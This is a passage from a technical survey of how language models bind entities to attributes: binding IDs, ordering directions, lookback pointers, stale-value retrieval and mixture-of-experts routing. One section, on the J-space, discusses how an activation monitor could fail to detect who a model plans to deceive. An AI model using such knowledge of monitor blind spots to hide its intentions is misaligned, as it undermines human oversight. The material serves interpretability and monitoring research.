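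Feng and Steinhardt tested this with interchange interventions on LLaMA-30B. They replaced the activations at one country's token with activations from another text. When asked about the person paired with that country, the model gave the answer for the new country, and its answer about the other person didn't change, so each token carries its own part of the information. They also altered the model's position encodings to swap the positions of the two names or the two countries. The answers barely changed, apart from a general tendency to favour countries that came later, so the model doesn't match names to countries by their exact positions.

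The most direct test exchanged the IDs themselves. If activations are sums, the average difference between second and first countries over many texts should cancel out the countries and leave b_A(1) − b_A(0). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the first country and subtracted it from the second. They did the same for names. The accuracies, measured against the original text, were:

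| Question about | No change | Countries' IDs exchanged | Names' IDs exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 99% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Second person | 100% | 3% | 1% | 99% |

An accuracy near zero means the model almost always chose the other person's country. Exchanging both sets of IDs restored the original pairing, as the theory predicts, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

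When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with other combinations of the ID vectors, the model could still bind as long as the two pairs received sufficiently different vectors, so the IDs are not a fixed list of labels. When the vectors were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. IDs also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, IDs taken from texts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own IDs and 33% for guessing. IDs taken from short biographies, where attributes are several tokens long, gave only 47%.

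Exchanging IDs worked better in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families. However, Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task on which the model used a mechanism they call direct binding instead of IDs.

### Order as a direction

Because the pairs are numbered, a binding ID might simply record their order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, examined this with texts that place seven objects in seven boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M. They collected the activations of the box's letter in the question that followed each text, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the first component arranged the boxes in the order they appeared in the text. Dai and colleagues call a box's position along this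 component its ordering ID.

Moving an activation along this direction changes the answer. In the example above, the model's original answer for Box Z was "coffee". One step along the direction changed it to "stone", two steps changed it to "map", and further steps produced objects from later in the text. Steps sometimes repeated or skipped an object because each ordering ID occupies a range of values. Averaged over many texts, though, an object's score peaked when the number of steps roughly matched its place in the list. Results were similar in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

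An entity that comes later in the order also comes later in the text, so Dai and colleagues separated the two by putting filler phrases of different lengths before the list. The filler moves every box without changing the order. The value along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler, but a high correlation with the order.

The ordering IDs of objects and boxes still matched when the text no longer related them, as in "the coffee and Box Z are scattered around", and the correlation was only slightly weaker than in the original texts. The direction therefore seems to track the order of items whether or not the text relates them. It can serve for binding when the first object goes with the first box, but matching IDs don't prove that the text states a relation. The interventions changed the question, not the list, so they don't show how the model assigns the tags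 when it first reads the text.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats content-independent ordering as a common finding across this literature. In its account, the ordering information forms at the entities' tokens in intermediate layers and then moves to the final token, where the model uses it to retrieve the answer. Researchers have since distinguished three retrieval mechanisms, of which order is only one. Order alone also can't be enough when an object changes boxes halfway through a text. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, identified a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that passes on the updated binding and uses it when a question mentions the entity.

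### Two indices that pick out a cell

A single ordering ID is not enough when each entity has several attributes. If Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin, the model must identify both the person and the relation a question is about. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, April 2026), from the group that proposed the ordering ID, proposes that models keep an entity index and a relation index that together specify a cell in a grid. If Jose is the second entity and residence the second relation, Berlin would occupy the cell where those two indices meet.

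The experiments used Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each text had three entities with up to four relations each, and another language model rewrote the texts as short stories to make them less repetitive. The texts covered five subject areas, including cities, jobs and family relations. Dai and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts both indices from the layer 15 activations at the attributes' tokens. They used partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions most predictive of the labels. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. Across 13 patterns of entities and relations, R² (the share of variance that the map explains) was about 0.95. Plotted along the top two directions, the attributes form a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

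To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues gave them a text in which Sean lives in Perm, then asked questions by analogy, such as "Sean to Perm, Jose to?" To answer "Berlin", the model must take the relation from "Perm" and the person from "Jose". They moved the activations of attributes to different points on the grid and measured the model's score for each attribute. An attribute scored highest inside its own cell, and its score fell gradually as they moved it away. Raising the relation index at "Perm" by one lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of Jose's next attribute. Large disturbances along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbances along random directions had little or no effect.

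The relation index follows the order in which the text first introduced the relations, so it is more than a count of words. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the order of the second and third entities' attributes, a map fitted on the shuffled texts still predicted the indices in the original texts with an R² of about 0.8, and vice versa. Meaning also affects the index, since attributes of similar relations lie close together on the grid.

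The grid's position changes somewhat with the subject. A map fitted on one subject often predicted the indices poorly on another. Dai and colleagues largely fixed this by shifting the activations by the average difference between the two subjects, and concluded that the grids have the same structure in different positions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they computed a separate shift for each cell, which would align the cell averages even if the grids had different structures. A single shift for the whole grid would be a stricter test. Either way, a fixed probe that reads the indices in stories about cities may need recalibrating for stories about jobs.

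Within a subject, the indices could help with monitoring. In texts that contradict a stereotype, for example by making the CEO a woman, Dai and colleagues were 94% accurate at telling from the token "female" which person it described. That is better than the published average for propositional probes, an earlier method for reading such facts from activations. However, all the main datasets were synthetic, and how the model assigns the indices is still an open question.

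### How tags develop and how many fit

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", to which the answer is "tall". They measured how often intervening on the binding ID switched the answer. The intervention switched it 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens, and nearly always with larger vocabularies. The rate was also lower, at 44%, when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Networks thus learn general tags when the training data is too varied for them to rely on particular words.

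Attention was not necessary, since a plain multilayer perceptron that received the whole sequence at once also switched its answer 100% of the time. Such a network has separate weights for each position in the input, so it could in principle store the pairs in separate slots without matching any tags. Li and Webb leave open how it does the task, and a successful intervention alone doesn't show how.

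If nearby IDs are hard to tell apart, as Feng and Steinhardt found, a model should make more mistakes as the number of pairs grows. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs a model can handle before its recall drops halfway to chance. Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew roughly as the 0.82 power of the parameter count, so doubling a model's size raised it by about 77%. But size didn't fully determine capacity. On a coarser version of the test, Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 with 3 billion reached the test's maximum of 24. These results describe behaviour and don't show that similar IDs cause the errors.

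### Testing the contents that a model can put into words

Binding matters for monitoring what a model is about to do. A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, but only the first is a reason to stop the model. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a small part of the residual stream, the J-space, that an observer can translate into words. Each direction in it corresponds to a word in the vocabulary and, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. They left open whether the J-space represents who does what to whom or only which concepts are involved.

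Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this in November 2026 with 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. They varied who acted on whom, the order of the two words and the grammatical construction, so that word order alone could not reveal the roles. Linear probes at the end of the sentence then had to say which role an entity had. Chance is 50%:

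| Probe reads from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The J-space did no better than a random subspace with equally few dimensions, even with non-linear probes. One would expect this if models use tags to bind attributes to entities. A tag for "first" or "second" stands for a place in the text and has no word of its own, so a tool that looks for directions associated with words is likely to miss it.

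The probe's high accuracy on the full residual stream holds only for pairs it saw in training. On a new pair, its accuracy at the end of the sentence was 28%, well below chance, so these probes did not learn a single direction for "the one who acts" that works for any two people.

The causal evidence is less clear. Dawlah and colleagues found directions that changed two of the models' outputs about roles, but pushing along them affected the binding no more than pushing along the direction of a person who wasn't in the sentence. This negative result provides little evidence, because the edits may have been too weak. When they checked the editing method separately by trying to swap one entity for another, it failed on all three models.

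Removing the ten most active J-space directions at the entity's token damaged binding in Gemma-3-27B-IT. Its accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%, though the model could still recall which participant matched a professional description. Removing a random subspace had almost no effect. Qwen3.6-27B showed no such damage. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell on both roles and recall, which makes the result hard to interpret. Probing the J-space therefore seems to yield an unbound list of concepts, although the J-space contributes to binding in some way in at least one model. A monitor that reads only the J-space's words could miss who is planning to deceive whom.

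### What stays fixed and what depends on order

In Feng and Steinhardt's formula, the activation at a country's token is f_A(a) + b_A(k). The first term depends on the country, and the second is a tag that depends on the pair's number. "France" can therefore have the same direction whether it is paired with Alice or Bob, and a fixed probe at that token can recognise it in either case. The fact that Alice lives in France has no fixed location, because the order of the context determines which tag her country has. Her country has the first tag if the text introduces her first, and the second tag if it introduces her second.

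The same applies to steering. A step along the ordering direction consistently makes the model use the next item in the list, but which object or country that is depends on the text. The step that changes coffee to stone in one text has a different result in another. A fixed vector therefore can't make the model put the stone in Box Z in every text, because the step needed depends on where the stone is in the list.

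In one of Li and Webb's networks, the code changes from one kind to the other within a few layers. The network had to continue a pair of tokens by repeating either the first or the second, depending on a rule. In its early layers, a probe trained under one rule to tell which token came first also worked perfectly under the other rule. In its last layers, the probe was wrong every time under the other rule, because the same direction now encoded the correct answer, which is the first token under one rule and the second under the other.

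The direction that encodes an attribute can also depend on context. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and looked for each character's trait at every later sentence. They could read a trait at its owner's sentences and, along different directions, at the next character's sentences. The probe weights for the two readings had a correlation of only 0.11. This resembles the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted, except that a simple rotation doesn't turn one set of directions into the other. A probe for "tall" therefore has to be specific to either the current character or the previous one.

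The model uses the two copies to answer different questions. When Bogdan and Lindsey asked it for the name of the tall character, replacing the activations at that character's tokens changed the answer, but replacing those at the next character's tokens did not. The copy at the next character's tokens mattered for other questions, such as who came after Alice. A probe can thus read a correct fact from a token that the model doesn't use to answer a question about that fact.

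If models rely on separate tokens to keep pairs apart, they should struggle when two pairs share a token. Bogdan and Lindsey tried sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where "food" belongs to both actions. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at saying who did what with which object, and several much larger models also regularly made mistakes, although most were nearly perfect when each action had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models in the test, usually answered correctly, so they may be able to bind pairs without a separate token for each.

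## How attention fetches information through pointers

A tag on a country's token helps a model answer a question only if a later token can retrieve it. In Feng and Steinhardt's account of binding, the model retrieves the attribute whose ID matches, but they leave open how it does this. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this retrieval through the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They found that the same attention pattern recurs several times and named it the lookback mechanism.

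### Pointer, address and payload

A lookback needs two copies of one piece of information:

1. An early token holds a reference, such as an ordering ID.
2. Attention copies the reference to a second token. This copy is the address, and the information beside it that the model may need later is the payload.
3. Attention also copies the reference to a third token, later in the text, where it becomes the pointer.
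4. An attention head at the third token matches the pointer with the address, attends to the second token and copies the payload from there.

If p is the pointer and a is the address, the match in step 4 depends on the dot product (W_Q p) · (W_K a), which is large when both come from the same reference. The pointer and address can be different vectors as long as the query and key matrices map them to similar directions.

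Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this because they process a text before any questions about it appear. Labelling information for later use takes less computation than working out every possible answer in advance. The mechanism resembles an induction head, a circuit that continues repeated sequences, but an induction head needs only one copy because the repeated token already contains the information needed for the match.

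### One story from text to answer

In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and according to the instructions, characters know only what they do or observe themselves. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model has to produce "coffee" from its activation at the colon.

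The model does this with two lookbacks. The first identifies which drink the question is about. The tokens for Carla and the cup carry the ordering IDs "second character" and "second object", and attention copies both to the "coffee" token, where they form an address. The payload at that token is the drink's ordering ID, "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup again, attention copies the same two IDs to the colon, where they form a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so attention copies "second drink" to the colon.

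In the second lookback, "second drink" acts as a pointer at the colon, and the same ID at the "coffee" token acts as its address. The payload this time is the word "coffee" itself. If the question were about Carla and the bottle, no drink would have a matching address (second character, first object), and the correct answer would be "unknown".

### Why a patched pointer leads to an unexpected answer

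Prakash and colleagues tested this account with interchange interventions on 80 samples that the model answered correctly. For the main test, they paired each story with a second one that used new drinks and introduced Carla and her cup first, so the answer to the second story was its first drink, "tea". They replaced the activation at the colon in the original run with the one from the second run, one layer at a time.

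After layer 56, the swap made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The second story doesn't contain the word "beer", so the patch can't have carried it. The patch carried a pointer to the first drink, which the model followed in the original story, where the first drink is beer. The same token therefore holds the pointer in the earlier layers and the payload in the later ones.

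Prakash and colleagues located the address in another test, where the second story had the same two sentences as the first in the opposite order. They replaced the activations at each drink's token with those of the same drink in the other story, which changed the ordering information but kept the word the same. Doing this in layers 33 to 38 made the model answer "beer" instead of "coffee", because the "beer" token now had the address that the question's pointer matched.

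They also swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and containers, where both copies originate. This changed the answer only when they held the drinks' tokens fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, as expected if both are copies of the same reference.

| Layers | Token | What the activation holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs |
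| 33–38 | Drinks | The address and the drink's ordering ID |
| 34–52 | Final token | A pointer to one of the drinks |
| After 56 | Final token | The drink itself |

The model uses a third lookback when the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, because it then needs to give Bob access to her knowledge. Swapping the activations at the sentence about visibility gave Bob this access in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those at the question and answer did so after layer 31. In the layers between, neither swap worked alone, but both together did, which suggests an address in one place and a pointer in the other that have to match. The payload is probably Carla's ordering ID, though stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

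### Three kinds of pointer

In these stories, "first" and "second" are enough to identify everything. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined longer lists and found that order becomes unreliable as a way of retrieving items from the middle. They distinguish three kinds of retrieval, which one pair of texts can separate:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
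| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | Tea | Pie |

They took the activation at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original run. The new answer reveals which kind of pointer the activation contained:

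- A positional pointer says "second pair", which leads to "jam" in the original text.
- A lexical pointer says "the pair with Ann", which leads to "ale".
- A reflexive pointer leads directly to the word "pie", wherever it occurs.

If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

A reflexive pointer already identifies the answer, but it is still useful because tokens can't attend to later ones. Suppose the context says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?" The "Tim" token can't hold an address for "tea", because the model processes "Tim" before "tea". However, the "tea" token can hold a reference to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this reference and uses it at the last token to find "Tim".

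The answer "pie" could also mean that the patch contained the retrieved word instead of a pointer to it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. The patched model did not output "cod", so the activation contained a pointer that had nothing to match. When they patched one layer later, the model output "cod", because it had already retrieved the word by then and could output it even though it wasn't in the original text.

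Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the tasks, and two of the models did all ten. With 20 groups of entities in the text, the positional pointer determined the answer almost by itself when it indicated the first or last group. When it indicated a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups close to the indicated one, so the positional signal is still present in the middle but imprecise. Linear probes for a group's position likewise separated the first and last groups easily but confused the middle ones, and did so more in longer lists.

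The other two mechanisms compensate for this gap. The model relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer is the first entity in its group and on the lexical mechanism when it is the last. It uses both when the answer is in between.

### How the three combine

To measure how much each mechanism contributes, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a simple model that gives each group i a score:

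score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers point to. The first term is a bell curve around p, whose width σ depends on p. The other two terms each add a weight, w_L or w_R, to only one group, and the size of the weight depends on the group.

They fitted this model to the answers of Gemma-2-2B after patching, in texts about musicians, genres and instruments. The following scores measure how similar its predictions were to Gemma's actual probabilities, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical):

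| Version of the model | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with a spike for position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| A positional spike alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
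| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full model reaches 95% agreement on average. Exact position alone, the prevailing explanation until then, reaches 44%, which is worse than treating all groups as equally likely. This comparison is harsh because the interventions deliberately made the three pointers disagree. In ordinary text, all three indicate the same group, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with one of the others, the language model consistently gave the answer those two pointers indicated. Position still matters in the full model, where removing it lowers agreement to about 67%.

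The mixture also depends on a model's architecture. The nine models all use rotary position encoding in every layer, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Many newer models vary the encoding between layers or leave it out of some layers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared 22 models of both types on 29 tasks with 20 entities each. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 models with uniform encoding and in none of the nine with non-uniform encoding. Position's share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

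These models also differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra examined three small models trained identically except for attention and position encoding. Limiting attention to nearby tokens in half of the layers did not make retrieval less positional. When they also removed the position encoding from the remaining layers, the ratio of positional to other retrieval fell from 0.30 to 0.14. A direction that represents order in an older model may therefore have less influence in a newer one.

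### A fixed vector that moves the pointer

If a pointer encodes "second fact" in the same way in every text, a fixed steering vector should be able to change which fact it points to. Zhou (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, using lists of four facts, such as who eats what. He averaged the change in the last token's activation when the question switches from one fact to another, then added this average to the activation in new lists with different names and contents. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect.

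Zhou also replaced the whole activation with one from another list. The models then answered with the fact at the corresponding place in the original list in 81%, 72% and 51% of cases. In later layers, the activation carried the content of the answer instead, as it did in Prakash and colleagues' stories.

The pointer encodes the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. If Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the activation was closer to the average for the second fact than to the average for the third. The vectors for later facts also lie close together, which fits the blurring that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed.

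Like a step along the ordering direction, Zhou's vector selects a place in the list, and the text determines what the model says.

### Longer and less rigid texts

Most of this evidence comes from short sentences built from templates, and the entities they introduce are often single words. Prakash and colleagues also analysed only questions that the model answered correctly, and most smaller models they tried couldn't do the task reliably. The experiments therefore show how a capable model can retrieve a fact under favourable conditions.

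Some of the results hold when the texts vary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms when they chose at random among 12 phrasings for each group. They also inserted filler sentences, up to 10,000 tokens in total. In Gemma-2-2B, a little filler barely changed the pattern, but more filler weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one more blurred. At 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. This might help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. However, the filler contained nothing to keep track of, so this experiment tests the effect of distance more than the effect of a complicated plot.

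The other tests on freer text are less conclusive. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs, Prakash and colleagues found a pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the payload after layer 59, close to their original results. They call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't make all the controlled changes with these stories. Zhou's vector still worked in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, but its success rates fell to 45%, 42% and 14%. It is still unclear how pointers work in connected prose, where references to the same person may vary and the information about them may change.

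*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) also reports some evidence of a pointer in vision-language models that have to name a panel in a picture. Blocking the pointer's direct route to the final token left 99.7% of answers unchanged, and blocking its indirect route through the tokens in between left 90.6% unchanged. Blocking both left only 25.3% unchanged. An experiment that blocks only one route can therefore easily miss a pointer.

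### What a probe at a fixed token and layer can read

A probe trained to read the drink from the colon in the story about Bob and Carla should work at layer 60, because the word has reached the colon by then, whichever token it came from. At layer 45 the activation encodes "second drink", and the interventions show no sign that the model is using the word itself at the colon yet. A probe could still seem to succeed at layer 45 if coffee always came second in its training stories, but it would have learned the order and would fail when the order changed.

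At layer 45, before retrieval, the answer is at the "coffee" token. If the question were about Bob and the bottle, it would be at the "beer" token. A probe can read the drink at either token, but only the question determines which drink is the answer. After retrieval, the answer's location is the same whatever the question.

Information that the question doesn't ask about may never reach the last token before the answer. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B texts about objects in seven boxes and probed that token. For objects mentioned in the text, probes could tell whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). A monitor that reads only this token would pick up the contents of one box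 and miss those of the other six.

An entity's token may also hold information about other entities. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used texts with two entities that each had one colour in reality and another in a painting. An entity's own colours were only 7 to 9 percentage points easier to decode than the other entity's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. When asked a question, the model seems to retrieve the information from its source instead of keeping a separate, lasting copy for each entity.

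### When the facts change

A text may say that Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and then that someone swaps their contents. The model can't revise its activations at the earlier tokens, because attention never passes information backwards. Oh and Demberg found that the model mostly keeps the original pairs and redirects the pointer when the question comes, rather than writing a new list of contents at the sentence about the swap. So a probe on the original sentence would still show the rabbit in Box R.

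One experiment separated the pointer from the payload by changing only where certain heads in Gemma-2-9B attended, not what they copied. It replaced their attention weights with those from a second text, which had different objects and the answer in a different place. This strongly raised the score of the object at that place in the original text, but barely affected the score of a new object from the second text.

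They also tested the match between pointer and address directly. Shifting the ID in Gemma-2-9B's queries moved the heads' main focus to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift. Shifting the keys as well reduced this to 12%, as expected if the two have to match. The evidence from the other models is weaker. Shifting the queries had little effect in the two Llama models, which responded mainly to changes in the keys, and all the effects were small in Gemma-3-12B.

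Removing an object works differently, and less well. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks the object as removed without tying the mark to a box. This is harmless if each object occurs only once, but it should cause an error when the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0 and the hat is in Box 3. In such cases, the model wrongly omitted the hat from the contents of Box 3 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time.

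### When a model retrieves an old value

When a text updates the same fact, it contains several possible answers to one question. Guo, Fang and colleagues studied what happens when a model picks the wrong one in *When Context Changes* (September 2026). In one of their dialogues, a user prefers to learn visually, later switches to reading, and then mentions that "visual" is no longer current. Asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". In a simpler test with repeated updates, 331 of its 333 errors were old values of the right variable.

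The current value was still present in the network. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer at the answer position, in 1,200 dialogues about preferences. When the models answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, only about 7 points lower than when they answered correctly. With shuffled labels, it gave 3 to 6%. A fixed probe can therefore read the current value at the answer position even when the model outputs a different one.

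Attention partly explains why the models give old values instead of current ones. Of Qwen's total attention to old and current values, the share on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so this measure doesn't explain Llama's errors.

Guo and colleagues also replaced parts of failed runs in Qwen with the corresponding parts of matched runs that succeeded. Replacing the keys at the old values closed 49% of the gap between the current and old values' scores, but replacing the key at the current value made the error worse. The old addresses therefore compete with the current one for attention. Five old values that each match the question as well as the current one would together receive five times as much attention as it does, even though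 the current value's score is unchanged.

A correction made at the time of the update may not last. In the small model Pythia-160M, replacing the key at the current value corrected 93% of errors when the question followed immediately, but only 9% when the rest of the dialogue, which mentioned the old value again, came before the question.

Finally, they increased the attention scores at the current value and reduced them at old ones. With an adjustment fitted to each input, accuracy rose from 16% to 95% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 42% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B. A constant adjustment helped much less in Qwen2.5-7B (from 38% to 69%) and hardly at all in Qwen2.5-14B. The method needs a program that has already identified the current value, and stating that value in the prompt worked better in the Qwen and Mistral models. The method is therefore more useful as evidence about the cause of the errors than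 as a practical fix.

Larger models make similar mistakes when the updates are complicated enough. Given logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both got all 40 right when given a summary of the final state instead. Guo and colleagues measured activations only in open models, so it is unknown whether competition between old and current addresses also causes these failures.

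## Mixture-of-experts routing and where features are kept

Attention determines which tokens a model reads from, and in a mixture-of-experts model the input also determines which weights process each token. Where a layer in an ordinary (dense) model has one MLP, a mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of weights but use only a small share of them for any one token. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that, on one public ranking, the top ten models with a disclosed architecture all used mixture-of-experts.

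If different experts process the same feature in different sentences, the component that handles the feature depends on the input. Whether this affects a probe on the residual stream depends on where the experts write their results.

### How the router works

Let h be a token's activation when it reaches the layer. The router has one weight vector rₑ for each expert e. Leaving out normalisation, the layer works as follows:

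1. The router gives each expert a score, sₑ = rₑ · h.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores.
3. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights gₑ.
4. Each selected expert processes the same activation h, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream:

h′ = h + Σ gₑ fₑ(h), summed over the selected experts

where fₑ(h) is the output of expert e. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, and Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 in each of its 48. In some models the softmax covers all experts, in others only the selected ones. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token. Training usually includes a penalty for using the experts unevenly, because otherwise a few of them can end up doing all the work.

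Each vector rₑ reads the same direction on every input, as a fixed probe does. The information used to select an expert therefore has a fixed location at each layer, even if the features that the expert processes do not.

Suppose activations have four components. The first is 1 if the word is "apple", the second is +1 in a recipe and −1 in computer code, and the other two are 0. The word "apple" has the activation (1, 1, 0, 0) in a recipe and (1, −1, 0, 0) in code. There are two experts, with router vectors r₁ = (0, 2, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0, −2, 0, 0), and the router selects one. In the recipe, the scores are 2 and −2, so the token goes to expert 1; in the code, they are −2 and 2, so it goes to expert 2. If the softmax is taken over only the selected experts, the chosen expert has a weight of 1.

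Suppose that both experts do the same job: when the first component is 1, they record that the word names a fruit by writing a 1. Expert 1 writes it to the third component. The outcome depends on where expert 2 writes:

| Direction in which expert 2 writes | "Apple" in the recipe | "Apple" in the code |
|---|---|---|
| The same as expert 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0) |
| Perpendicular | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 1) |
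| Opposite | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, −1, 0) |

The layer only adds to the residual stream, so the first component is the same everywhere and a fixed probe for the word "apple" works in all cases. A fixed probe for "fruit" on the third component works only if both experts write in the same direction. If they write in perpendicular directions, the result resembles code A, which a linear probe can still read if its training data includes both contexts. If they write in opposite directions, the result resembles code C, where the two contexts cancel.

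Real models can route the same word to different experts in different contexts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in everyday text and in code. The selected experts were mostly the same in the first layer, but overlapped less in later layers. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, compared 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the selected experts overlapped less when the word had a different meaning in each sentence. The difference was largest in the middle layers, and larger in DeepSeek-R1 than in the smaller Mixtral models.

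All experts in a layer read from and write to the same residual stream, so a difference in routing does not determine which row of the table applies. In the two Granite models examined in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), the experts' combined output enters the residual stream just as a dense MLP's output would, so methods that analyse a layer's total output still work. Comparing the layer's neurons between two sentences does not work, because the sentences may go to different experts, which have no neurons in common.

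### Whether experts write a feature in the same direction

A direct test would be to take tokens that share a feature but go to different experts, and compare the directions the experts add for that feature. No one seems to have published this measurement, so the evidence is indirect.

An expert's size limits the directions it can write to. Bistras and Johnson (2026) point out in *The Router Already Knows* that an expert in Gemma 4 26B-A4B computes its output from 704 neurons, so its outputs lie in a subspace with at most 704 of the residual stream's 2,816 dimensions. If these subspaces were random, an expert's closest match to a direction chosen in advance would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 (the square root of 704/2,816). But training can align the subspaces, and 128 experts that each used 704 dimensions would have to overlap. Experts can therefore share directions, although the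 architecture doesn't force them to.

When several experts process the same token, their outputs tend to point in different directions. In text embedding models, *Geometry-Preserving Aggregation for Mixture-of-Experts Embedding Models* (2026) found that most pairs of outputs were more than 40 degrees apart. *FastMMoE* (2025) found that outputs for image tokens were nearly perpendicular in most layers of the vision-language model InternVL3.5, though less so after a reduction to 32 dimensions. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared subspaces associated with different experts in six models and found that the separation between experts was about as large as the variation within a single expert (median ratio 0.97).

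These measurements don't isolate individual features. Two experts that process the same token may add different information about it, so their outputs could differ even if every feature had only one direction.

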